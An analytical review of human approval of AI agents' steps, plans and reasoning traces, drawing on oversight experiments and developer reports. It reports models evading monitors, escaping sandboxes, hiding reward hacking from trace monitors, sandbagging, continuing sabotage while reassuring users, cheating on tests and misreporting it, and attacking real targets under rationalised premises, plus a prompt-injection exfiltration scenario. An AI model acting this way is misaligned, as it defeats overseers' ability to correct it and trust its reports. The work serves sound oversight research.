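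Hossain and colleagues varied what the reviewers saw. In one of their scenarios, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

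| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Approvals of bad requests fell by 31 percentage points from the first display to the last, while approvals of legitimate ones fell by only 6, so the reviewers got better at telling them apart and didn't just become stricter. Most of the gain came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, and the plausible effects range from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The history came from a trusted recorder that doesn't use the agent's own account of its work, so the experiment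 is good evidence for giving reviewers context but doesn't show whether the agent's reasoning would help as much as a log.

### Plans

Refusing a command leaves the agent free to try another way of doing the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools let users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out an approach. Rejecting a plan comes closer to ruling out the approach than refusing a single command does.

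Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely, since rejecting that many plans requires having opinions about them. But these rates don't measure how much danger each kind of review catches. Most permission requests are for safe, routine commands, so a perfect reviewer might reject fewer than 3% of them.

A user may also reject a plan over taste, because it adds a library they dislike or changes more files than they wanted. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports from interviews that developers revise plans with their agents and add their own solutions, so rejection is an ordinary part of working out what to do. If users rejected plans only over taste, they would still reject 39% of the dangerous ones by chance. But their comments would be about matters such as the library, and the revised plan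 would probably contain the same danger.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. Its 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, now a very old OpenAI model, for six everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the assistant's initial plans were correct and three were flawed. One flawed plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, so the assistant carried out only one of them.

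About half of the participants couldn't edit the plans and only said whether they trusted them to produce a correct outcome. Averaged over the tasks, about 13% of these people distrusted the flawed plans and about the same share distrusted the correct ones, so they did no better than if they hadn't read the plans. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed in difficulty.

The other participants could edit the plans, and most of them did. Editing raised the success rate on the currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the average quality of the correct plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Some of this decline may be due to the rigid format, which required exactly one action for each main step.

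None of the flaws was an unacceptable method. A plan to "log in with Maria's password" would probably alarm more people than one that omits a detail of a bank transfer, so the 13% may understate how well people would do at step approval. But in a plan for unfamiliar software, a dangerous step can look like any other line of jargon.

A newer experiment suggests that plans do more to prevent problematic actions than to help people notice them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four kinds of oversight. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the oversight involved a plan, but plans didn't improve people's ability to stop such actions as much once they were visible. Reviewing the plan may have steered the agents away from risky situations, which is useful even if the reviewers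 spotted nothing.

Showing the plan while the agent works can also distract the person supervising it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents through a split screen that showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly. An agent that waits for approval at each step avoids this problem but works more slowly.

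### Steps in a reasoning trace

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace led to a later one. They used traces from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solving grade-school mathematics problems. To find the real dependencies, they removed one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later sentence again.

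In symbols, let q be the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ the sentences so far, and M the next sentence the model writes. An earlier sentence s꜀ influences sentence t if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀) ≠ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

where ≠ means that the two results differ in meaning. The researchers switched off the randomness in the models' writing, so that only the missing sentence could cause a change. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers discarded borderline cases.

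Each question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the later sentence. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the participant has to find what led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

- an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
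- "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is the remark about breaking the problem down, although the restatement seems more obvious because it contains the number. Without that remark, the model started to work out what to find first. It still wrote that each sprint was 60 metres without the restatement, presumably because the number was also in the problem.

Eighty people answered 50 questions each and got 29% right on average, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant got 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. People did worse than guessing on questions with Qwen-3's traces, getting 21% right.

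The test can miss a sentence's importance when another sentence contains the same fact. Removing either one may change nothing, although the model would go wrong if both were removed. A participant who picks the restatement of James's problem is wrong by the researchers' definition, but the choice is reasonable. The problems were also very easy, and agents' traces about files and passwords may be easier or harder to follow.

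Still, the result undermines reading a trace as an explanation of the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent falsely writes that it created a folder, and several sentences later proposes to delete it. A reviewer might correct the claim and expect the agent to drop the deletion. But the proposal may depend on some other sentence, in which case the agent will still try to delete the folder. It would be safer to reject the deletion as well. Similarly, in training, a person who rewards the sentence that seems to have led to a good decision may be rewarding one that had no effect on it.

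The result doesn't affect a reviewer's ability to judge whether a proposed method is acceptable. The reviewer can reject a proposal to use a colleague's password, or check whether the agent really created the folder, without knowing which earlier sentence led to the proposal. They need to understand the proposal and know who owns the password or the folder.

People can judge an agent's method correctly and still accept a wrong answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, with 12 participants each, on traces from an agent that uses a web browser. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Sometimes the process was reasonable, but the agent had made a mistake in carrying it out. In one case, a participant believed a log that recorded three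 items going into a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two, an error that approving the steps would not have caught.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

Reviewers can't rely on feeling sure that they have caught an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers checked an agent's code, some of which contained defects that the visible tests missed. They fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while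 beginners fixed 17%.

Nobody seems to have tested how well people can spot unacceptable methods by reading the traces of working agents, though this is the experiment most needed to evaluate step approval. It would have to include many harmless traces for each harmful one, since people appear to catch a much smaller share of problems when problems are rare.

### How many steps people can review

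*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 355,942 tool calls, or about 61 per session. If each call and the thought behind it count as one step, the experiments above give a rough idea of how long reviewing them all would take.

| Reviewer's task | Time per step | One session of 61 steps | Ten sessions |
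|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an action described in plain words (Yan) | 8 s | 8 min | 1 h 20 min |
| Judge an action with its history arranged for review (Hossain and colleagues) | 33 s | 34 min | 5 h 40 min |
| Trace one dependency in the reasoning (Levy and colleagues) | 52 s | 53 min | 8 h 50 min |

Careful review may take longer than this. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

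Serious problems are also rare. GPT-6 Astra had about one serious flag per 1,600 coding tasks. At that rate, and with 61 steps per task, a reviewer would read nearly 98,000 steps for each serious case and might still miss it. This would take about 217 hours at 8 seconds a step, though the real figure may be lower because OpenAI's tasks were single turns of a conversation and probably shorter.

Reviewers can save time by checking only the steps that look dangerous. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 0.3% of tool calls matched a list of irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions. That is about one call in every five sessions, so a person could spend several minutes on each. But a list like this omits methods that nobody foresaw. A model that picks out unusual steps could find some of them.

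Such a filter can miss many harmful steps and still be worth using, because reviewers get worse as they read more steps. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps, and a reviewer catches 17% of the harmful ones among the first 50 they read and 5% after that, as the testers did with commands. A reviewer who reads every step catches 0.1 × 17% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.2% of the harmful ones on average. If a filter selects 50 steps that include half of the harmful ones, the reviewer catches 0.5 × 17% = 8.5%. The reviewer catches more with the filter than without it as long as the filter selects more than about 36% of the harmful steps. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues similarly that sending too many decisions to a tiring reviewer can reduce safety.

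An attacker could exploit this by making an agent send a stream of harmless requests before the harmful one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down. Limiting the number of requests would help, provided the agent stops at the limit instead of continuing without review.

Random sampling doesn't need a list of dangers. If a reviewer reads a share q of the steps and recognises a harmful one with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of k harmful steps is

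1 − (1 − qd)ᵏ

If a tenth of the steps are sampled and d is 50%, a single harmful step has a 5% chance of being caught. An agent that uses the same bad method in 50 tasks has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. Sampling is therefore good for finding repeated bad methods, both in training and when deciding whether to keep using a model, but it is a poor way to prevent a single irreversible deletion.

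Judging larger units saves the most time. Reviewing a plan takes five minutes, while reviewing each step of a typical session takes about half an hour at 33 seconds per step. But the reviewer can't object to anything the plan leaves out, and the agent may depart from the plan. Its final report is a poor guide to whether it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. To find out whether the agent kept to the plan, the reviewer has to read the log of its actions, which uses up much of the time saved.

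## When approval depends on the reasoning being a true record

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led the model to act. Practice or a clearer display might help reviewers who misread a trace, but neither would help if the trace is unfaithful, because even a careful reader would be misled. Whether step approval needs a faithful trace depends on what the approval is for.

### Commitments and evidence

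An approved step can serve as a commitment that limits what happens next. Suppose the deployment agent writes "ask Maria for access, wait for her answer, then deploy", and the user approves. A second agent could then do the work using only that text, or software could compare each action with the text and block a login under anyone else's name. As long as the work follows the plan, it doesn't matter even if the first agent would rather have used Maria's password and wrote the plan only to get it approved.

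The same step can be evidence of what the agent believes or wants. A user who reads "I created this folder an hour ago" learns why the agent is about to delete it only if the trace accurately reflects the agent's reasoning. If it doesn't, the user may be worse informed than someone who read nothing.

Most people who approve a plan probably hold the agent to it and also conclude from it that the agent has understood the job. The difference matters because a company can use permissions and checks to help hold the agent to the plan, but has no comparable way to make the agent's written reasoning a true record of how it reasoned.

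Commitments can also fail, because the approved text has to mean the same thing to whoever carries it out as it does to the reviewer. In the loan experiment, the summary conveyed nationality through its tone. Someone could restate the plan in plain terms before the second agent receives it, though this might lose details the agent needs.

Comparing actions with the plan can also fail. In December 2026 AISI published tests in which it asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards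 off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. Checking whether an agent keeps to a plan should be somewhat easier, since the monitor could compare the agent's actions with the plan.

### What each benefit requires

| Benefit | What must be true if the step is a commitment | What must be true if the step is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Catching an unforeseen method | The plan names the method, and a check stops the agent from switching to another | The trace mentions the method before the agent uses it |
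| Correcting a false premise | The action goes ahead only after someone has checked the premise | The action really depends on that premise |
| Detecting a hidden purpose | Little helps, because a plan can limit methods but not aims | The trace reveals the purpose |

A user can catch a bad method in a plan even if the plan isn't a true record of the agent's reasoning. If the plan includes using Maria's password and the user strikes that out, the user loses almost nothing even if the agent never meant to use it. But the plan has to be specific. "Get access and deploy" doesn't rule out borrowing a password, so an agent that borrows one has arguably followed the plan.

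When an agent's stated reasoning contains a false premise, the faithfulness of that reasoning matters only if the reviewer corrects the premise without also blocking the action. Such a correction will stop the agent from deleting a colleague's folder only if the false belief was its reason for doing so, while refusing the deletion works whatever the agent believes.

Faithfulness matters most when an agent may have a hidden purpose. A reviewer can take a bad purpose seriously even if it appears in a generally unreliable trace, because an agent has little reason to invent one. But to rely on a good purpose, the reviewer has to trust that a bad one would have appeared in the trace.

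The difference can be calculated. Let p be the share of steps with an unacceptable purpose, r the share of those whose trace reveals it, and f the share of acceptable steps whose trace looks bad anyway. When a trace looks clean, the chance that the purpose is unacceptable is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions have a bad purpose, and 1% of harmless actions have traces that look incriminating. If traces reveal 80% of bad purposes, a clean trace lowers the chance of a bad one from 1% to 0.2%. If they reveal only 25%, a clean trace lowers it only to 0.8%, so the reviewer learns very little, but an incriminating trace still raises it to about 20%. A reviewer with unreliable traces can therefore still stop an agent because of an incriminating trace, but should be slow to let it continue just because a trace is clean.

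### Influences that never appear in the trace

Researchers often test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by planting something that could influence the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. In April 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, then examined the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases on average and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%, Exame reported.

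In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for their answers instead of mentioning the hints. This is more troubling for step approval than simply omitting a hint, because it gives an uninformed reviewer a false justification to approve.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is unfaithful. A model's computation involves a huge number of operations, so any summary in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava distinguish a trace that is incomplete in this way from one that is false. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to traces that had failed the hint test, more than half of the traces passed in some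 models. When they allowed the models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

They also showed that a hint can work through the written steps without appearing in them. Suppose a hint points to answer C, and the model writes an argument that focuses on C's merits and then chooses C. That argument may be how the model reached C, even if it never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting the hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

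Their reply helps step approval in one way. If the written steps affect the answer, a reviewer who corrects a step can change what the model does. The reply doesn't help a reviewer who is looking for a particular fact. If the agent picked a login because it had seen Maria's password in a file, and the trace leaves that out, the reviewer misses it whether the trace is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

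*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also reason unfaithfully on standard benchmarks with no planted hints or other changes. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

More recent evidence from agents points the same way. AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated by breaking a stated rule or going outside the task to reach the goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often didn't reason about the cheating in their traces, and some wrote hardly anything before the flagged action. When AISI asked them afterwards, they identified what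 they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then went ahead. A reviewer who could refuse actions could have stopped those, but not the ones preceded by an almost empty trace.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise continuing to use reasoning traces for communication and monitoring, but not treating a trace as a sufficient explanation without further verification. That seems about right for step approval, though the reviewer still has to work out what the verification should be.

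### How far models can shape what they write

Omissions caused by compression are presumably unsystematic. It would be worse if a model could choose what to leave out. OpenAI tested a modest version of this ability in a March 2026 study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. OpenAI gave models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1.

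The models often wrote in their traces that they were failing to follow the instruction, then kept failing. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning. In one openly available model, compliance dropped by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

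OpenAI took this as good news and proposed repeating the test on each new model as an early warning. Within months, the test produced such a warning. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (very roughly 550 to 950 words), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9%, according to Financial Express.

That measures ability rather than inclination, and writing in lowercase differs from leaving out a motive. But OpenAI also tested Astra more directly. When instructed to, Astra could underperform on evaluations without getting caught, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

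The argument behind that conclusion is the best one for trusting traces. A model has to write out its thinking to solve a hard problem, so whatever thinking the task requires should appear in the trace. This doesn't hold for tasks the model can do without writing, so it matters how hard a task must be before the model has to write.

AISI measured this by asking models to solve mathematics problems without any written working. According to 凤凰网, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with an estimated 6 minutes for the hardest problems any earlier tested model could solve. A lot of office work would take a skilled person less than 40 minutes, and so would many of the bad methods in this area, such as using a password found in a configuration file, which requires no mathematics.

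AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out unprompted in real use. It still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

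Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model's traces are readable by default and that it can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, but that it then performs worse on hard tasks. This fits the argument about necessity. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some settings in OpenAI's November tests.

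Models also often notice when they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. Exame describes an OpenAI study of six models in which between 57% and 83.7% of traces from one test contained such a suspicion, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. Traces from ordinary work may therefore be more or less candid than traces from tests, and the tests alone can't show which.

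### Conclusions that let the agent continue

A trace can mislead even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. AISI found an example in the most serious incident from its July 2026 cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its own earlier actions, then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would do harm. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but according to The Indian Express, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked, the model would agree that attacking would be harmful, and would then attack. In its reasoning, it justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never made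 the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real, which a merely confused model should also have done.

AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue. It was more frequent in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models, and AISI saw similar inconsistencies in other developers' models, including GPT-6 Astra. But capability may not be the main cause. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. AISI studied only cybersecurity tests, and it warned that traces alone cannot establish what drove the model.

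Anthropic reached a similar view of a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, they were much more likely to recognise the real internet than the original had been during the task. When the evidence was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

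This case weakens what looked like the easiest benefit of step approval, which is that a reviewer can correct a false premise. The reviewer could have checked the plainly stated premise "This is a simulation" in a minute. But if the reviewer had replied "No, it's real" and let the agent carry on, the agent would quite likely have continued the attack and given a new reason. The reviewer would have had to forbid the upload itself, which turns the approval back into a commitment. People already struggle to tell which sentence in a trace led to which, and here the apparent link between the premise and the attack was partly a rationalisation.

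With Claude Opus 4.7, however, correcting a false premise did some good. The model attacked a real company because it assumed that the company was part of its exercise, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Developers could therefore test a premise that matters by changing it, rerunning the agent many times from the same point and seeing whether the action changes. Many runs are necessary because a single one can mislead. An internal Anthropic research model realised that its target was real and stopped, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

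Anthropic initially reported on 30 July that its models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. It now regrets making such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". If researchers with the full transcripts drew that conclusion from the models' statements, a user with half a minute to review each step probably will too.

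One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads reasoning after the fact, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. It would have caught the other two incidents that Anthropic examined closely. The auto mode classifier, which never receives the reasoning, would have blocked two of the three.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

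All these traces came from models whose developers try not to train them on the content of their reasoning. Using step approval in training does train a model on that content, at least where the approved step is part of the trace. The model then gets the same reward whether it reasons in a way people endorse or just writes reasoning that looks as if people should endorse it.

Penalties for bad reasoning have the same flaw. The deployment agent succeeds 90% of the time with the borrowed password and 60% of the time when it asks for access, and each success earns a reward of 1. Suppose the developers deduct 0.5 whenever the trace contains a plan to use someone else's password.

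| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Uses the password and writes down the plan | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Asks for access | 0.6 |
| Uses the password without writing down the plan | 0.9 |

The penalty makes asking better than open cheating, so an agent that always wrote down its plans would learn to ask. But an agent that can plan without writing does best by cheating without recording its plan. Whether the penalty works therefore depends on the agent's ability to plan without writing, which has just risen sharply in GPT-6 Astra.

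In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, and it learned to make the tests pass without doing the work. A second model, acting as a monitor, caught this far more often when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions, because the first model openly wrote what it was going to do. The researchers then based part of the reward on the monitor's judgment. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more, the model largely stopped revealing the cheating in its reasoning but continued much of it, and the monitor could no longer detect it.

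The result doesn't show that every form of step approval must fail this way. In Baker's experiment, cheating still earned a reward for passing the tests, as the password does in the table. MONA would remove that later reward, but not the incentive to make a poor step look good to the approver. Having the approver judge the proposed action without seeing the trace would weaken that incentive, but would also leave the approver with less to judge by.

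Developers can also put training pressure on traces by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind, and according to the post, the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Nobody has shown how much the error changed these models' traces. Redwood argues that it lowers confidence in them, and that a company that can't reliably keep traces out of the reward will have trouble once more of the work is automated.

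Training pressure probably doesn't fully explain the decline. GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor despite OpenAI's stated commitment not to apply such pressure directly. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, who works on this at OpenAI, told followers the company was still investigating the reasons. He was "deeply worried" by the trend because trace monitoring currently has no good substitute.

### Approving a plan and leaving the trace alone

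The obvious reply is to use separate texts for approval and for evidence. The agent reasons privately, and developers never reward or penalise that reasoning. It then writes a plan for a person to approve, and developers can give that approval any weight in training. The plan serves as a commitment, so it needn't be a sincere account of the agent's reasoning, and the private reasoning remains available as evidence.

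This seems to be the best arrangement available, but rewarding the plan creates an incentive to write plans that people like, including plans that leave out what they would object to. AISI measured something close to this in tests where a model takes over work that already includes sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. AISI also found that Mythos Preview frequently reasoned privately about the sabotage while presenting its work to users as harmless.

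A person who approved only the text meant for users would have missed that sabotage. But the finding also supports the reply, because AISI could detect the mismatch only by reading a private trace in which the model was still fairly candid. If developers had rewarded the model for making its trace match the plan, it might have learned to make both look harmless.

The separation may also be incomplete, because the same model writes both texts. Training it to produce reassuring plans could make its private reasoning more reassuring as well. Run-time approval can have a similar effect. If a company later trains its next agent on sessions that users approved after reading the traces, traces that read well are more likely to end up in the training data. Even within one session, an agent that redrafts after each refusal gets more chances to find wording that passes. If each draft has a one-in-ten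 chance of getting a bad method past the reviewer, ten independent drafts give a 65% chance that at least one does. The company could limit redrafts and exclude from training any session where the reviewer's decision relied on the private trace.

Developers' current practice covers part of this. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on traces, a slightly weaker commitment than in its March study, which ruled out direct pressure altogether. When it releases models, it reports how monitorable and controllable their reasoning is. While OpenAI was developing Astra, its internal monitors read everything the agents did, including their traces, and alerted people who could stop the work. This uses traces as grounds for stopping an agent, which is the use that holds up best when traces are unreliable.

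Anthropic evidently means to keep reasoning traces out of the reward, since Redwood's complaint is about traces being included by accident. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve plans, but a plan commits the agent only as far as later checks hold it to the plan. Outside pressure to report on traces is also growing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among those who asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), under the European Union's code of practice, developers file such a report with the EU's AI Office.

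No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on approved plans, left its trace unrewarded, and then checked whether the trace stayed as candid as before. Such an experiment would need a comparison agent trained only on outcomes, and tasks in which a bad method is tempting but easy to recognise from the agent's actions, so that researchers could tell a candid trace from one that merely sounds good.

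## Where step approval is redundant and how to measure what it adds

Step approval adds nothing if another safeguard would have stopped the same action, even when the trace is accurate and the reviewer reads it carefully. For many kinds of action, a safeguard that takes less effort would have stopped it.

### Questions that already have an answer

A reviewer adds little when the possible actions are few and all listed. For example, a company can write its whole file access policy in a formal language, and a program called a policy engine then decides whether a given person may open a given file. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three language models judged 1,215 requests from public examples for two such engines. The best model agreed with the engine on 99.1% of them, and the others on 84.2% and 69.4%.

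The best model's only wrong approval let a user view a folder when they owned only one document in it. An agent could make that request sound reasonable, and a reviewer might well agree, but the policy doesn't allow it. The engine's answer is correct by definition, so a second opinion can only introduce errors, unless the policy itself is wrong. A closed rule, which forbids whatever it doesn't list, also has the fewest drawbacks here.

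Step approval is redundant for absolute prohibitions too, because no reasoning should override them. Claude Code calls these hard denies, and by default they cover sending data such as code or passwords outside the organisation. According to Anthropic's documentation, even a direct request from the user doesn't lift one. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Asking a reviewer to weigh the agent's reasons would waste time, and if the reviewer could make exceptions, a persuasive agent might get one.

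A hard deny is still a sentence that a model has to interpret. In March, before it announced hard denies, Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised, and the classifier let 5.7% through. For actions that must never run, the documentation recommends a permission that denies them, which administrators set and software checks before the classifier runs. Anthropic says these denials apply in every mode, including the one that skips all prompts. Denials that rely on matching text can also miss commands. For example, one that blocks commands beginning with "git push" doesn't match the same command with an option after "git". A person reading the step "now push the code" would notice the push, but so would a check that inspects the full command.

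People don't always forbid an action outright when doing so would help them. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Every action that read private data went beyond the assigned task, so "never" would have blocked all of these actions without blocking any useful work. Only 10 participants chose it. Another 23 chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 prompts they received. Choosing "ask" was understandable because they didn't know which cases would come up, but it protected them less.

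### Results that are easy to check and undo

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete temporary build files and recompile a program, and the agent runs the project's clean-up script. In one project the script deletes only the temporary files, but in another it also deletes the source code. An accurate trace of the agent's reasoning would contain the same plan in both projects, because the agent doesn't know what the script will do, so a reviewer would approve it both times.

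In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue for judging a command by its effects instead of its text. Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command in a sandbox without network access, and gives a second model a short report of the effects. If the second model rejects them, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

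The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked 1.0% of these.

They also varied how much the approving model read. Without the report of effects, giving the model the full conversation instead of just the command reduced harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the model then blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report and only the command, one task in 102 ended in harm, and the model blocked no harmless twins. Adding the full conversation raised the number of harmful outcomes to eight, though the researchers ran each task only once. If a reviewer can see the result before it becomes permanent, further context seems to add little.

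This works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent its changes afterwards and leaves it to undo them. On a second set of tasks, this system didn't reduce harm (21.2% of cases, compared with 19.7% with no approval), because the agent couldn't take back a password it had already sent. A tool could also run harmlessly in the sandbox and cause damage later.

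Some reversible mistakes are still worth catching early, because later steps build on them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when an agent should interrupt its user, weighing the time a check takes against the expected time to find a mistake and redo everything after it. In an experiment with 48 people, scheduling checks according to this model shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The users checked results, so the experiment is stronger evidence for checking an agent's work partway through than for approving its reasoning.

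### Requests that expose the problem

Comparing an action with what the user asked for is sometimes enough. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- An upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next.
- During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs on a shared cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs.
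- A user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account.

The classifier never receives the agent's reasoning, so it caught all of these actions without it. The billing case is the clearest because the requested access and the chosen role plainly contradict each other. Anthropic doesn't say what the user in the second case had asked for, but a rule against mass deletion would probably have covered that case. Anthropic selected these successes, so they don't show how often similar actions get through.

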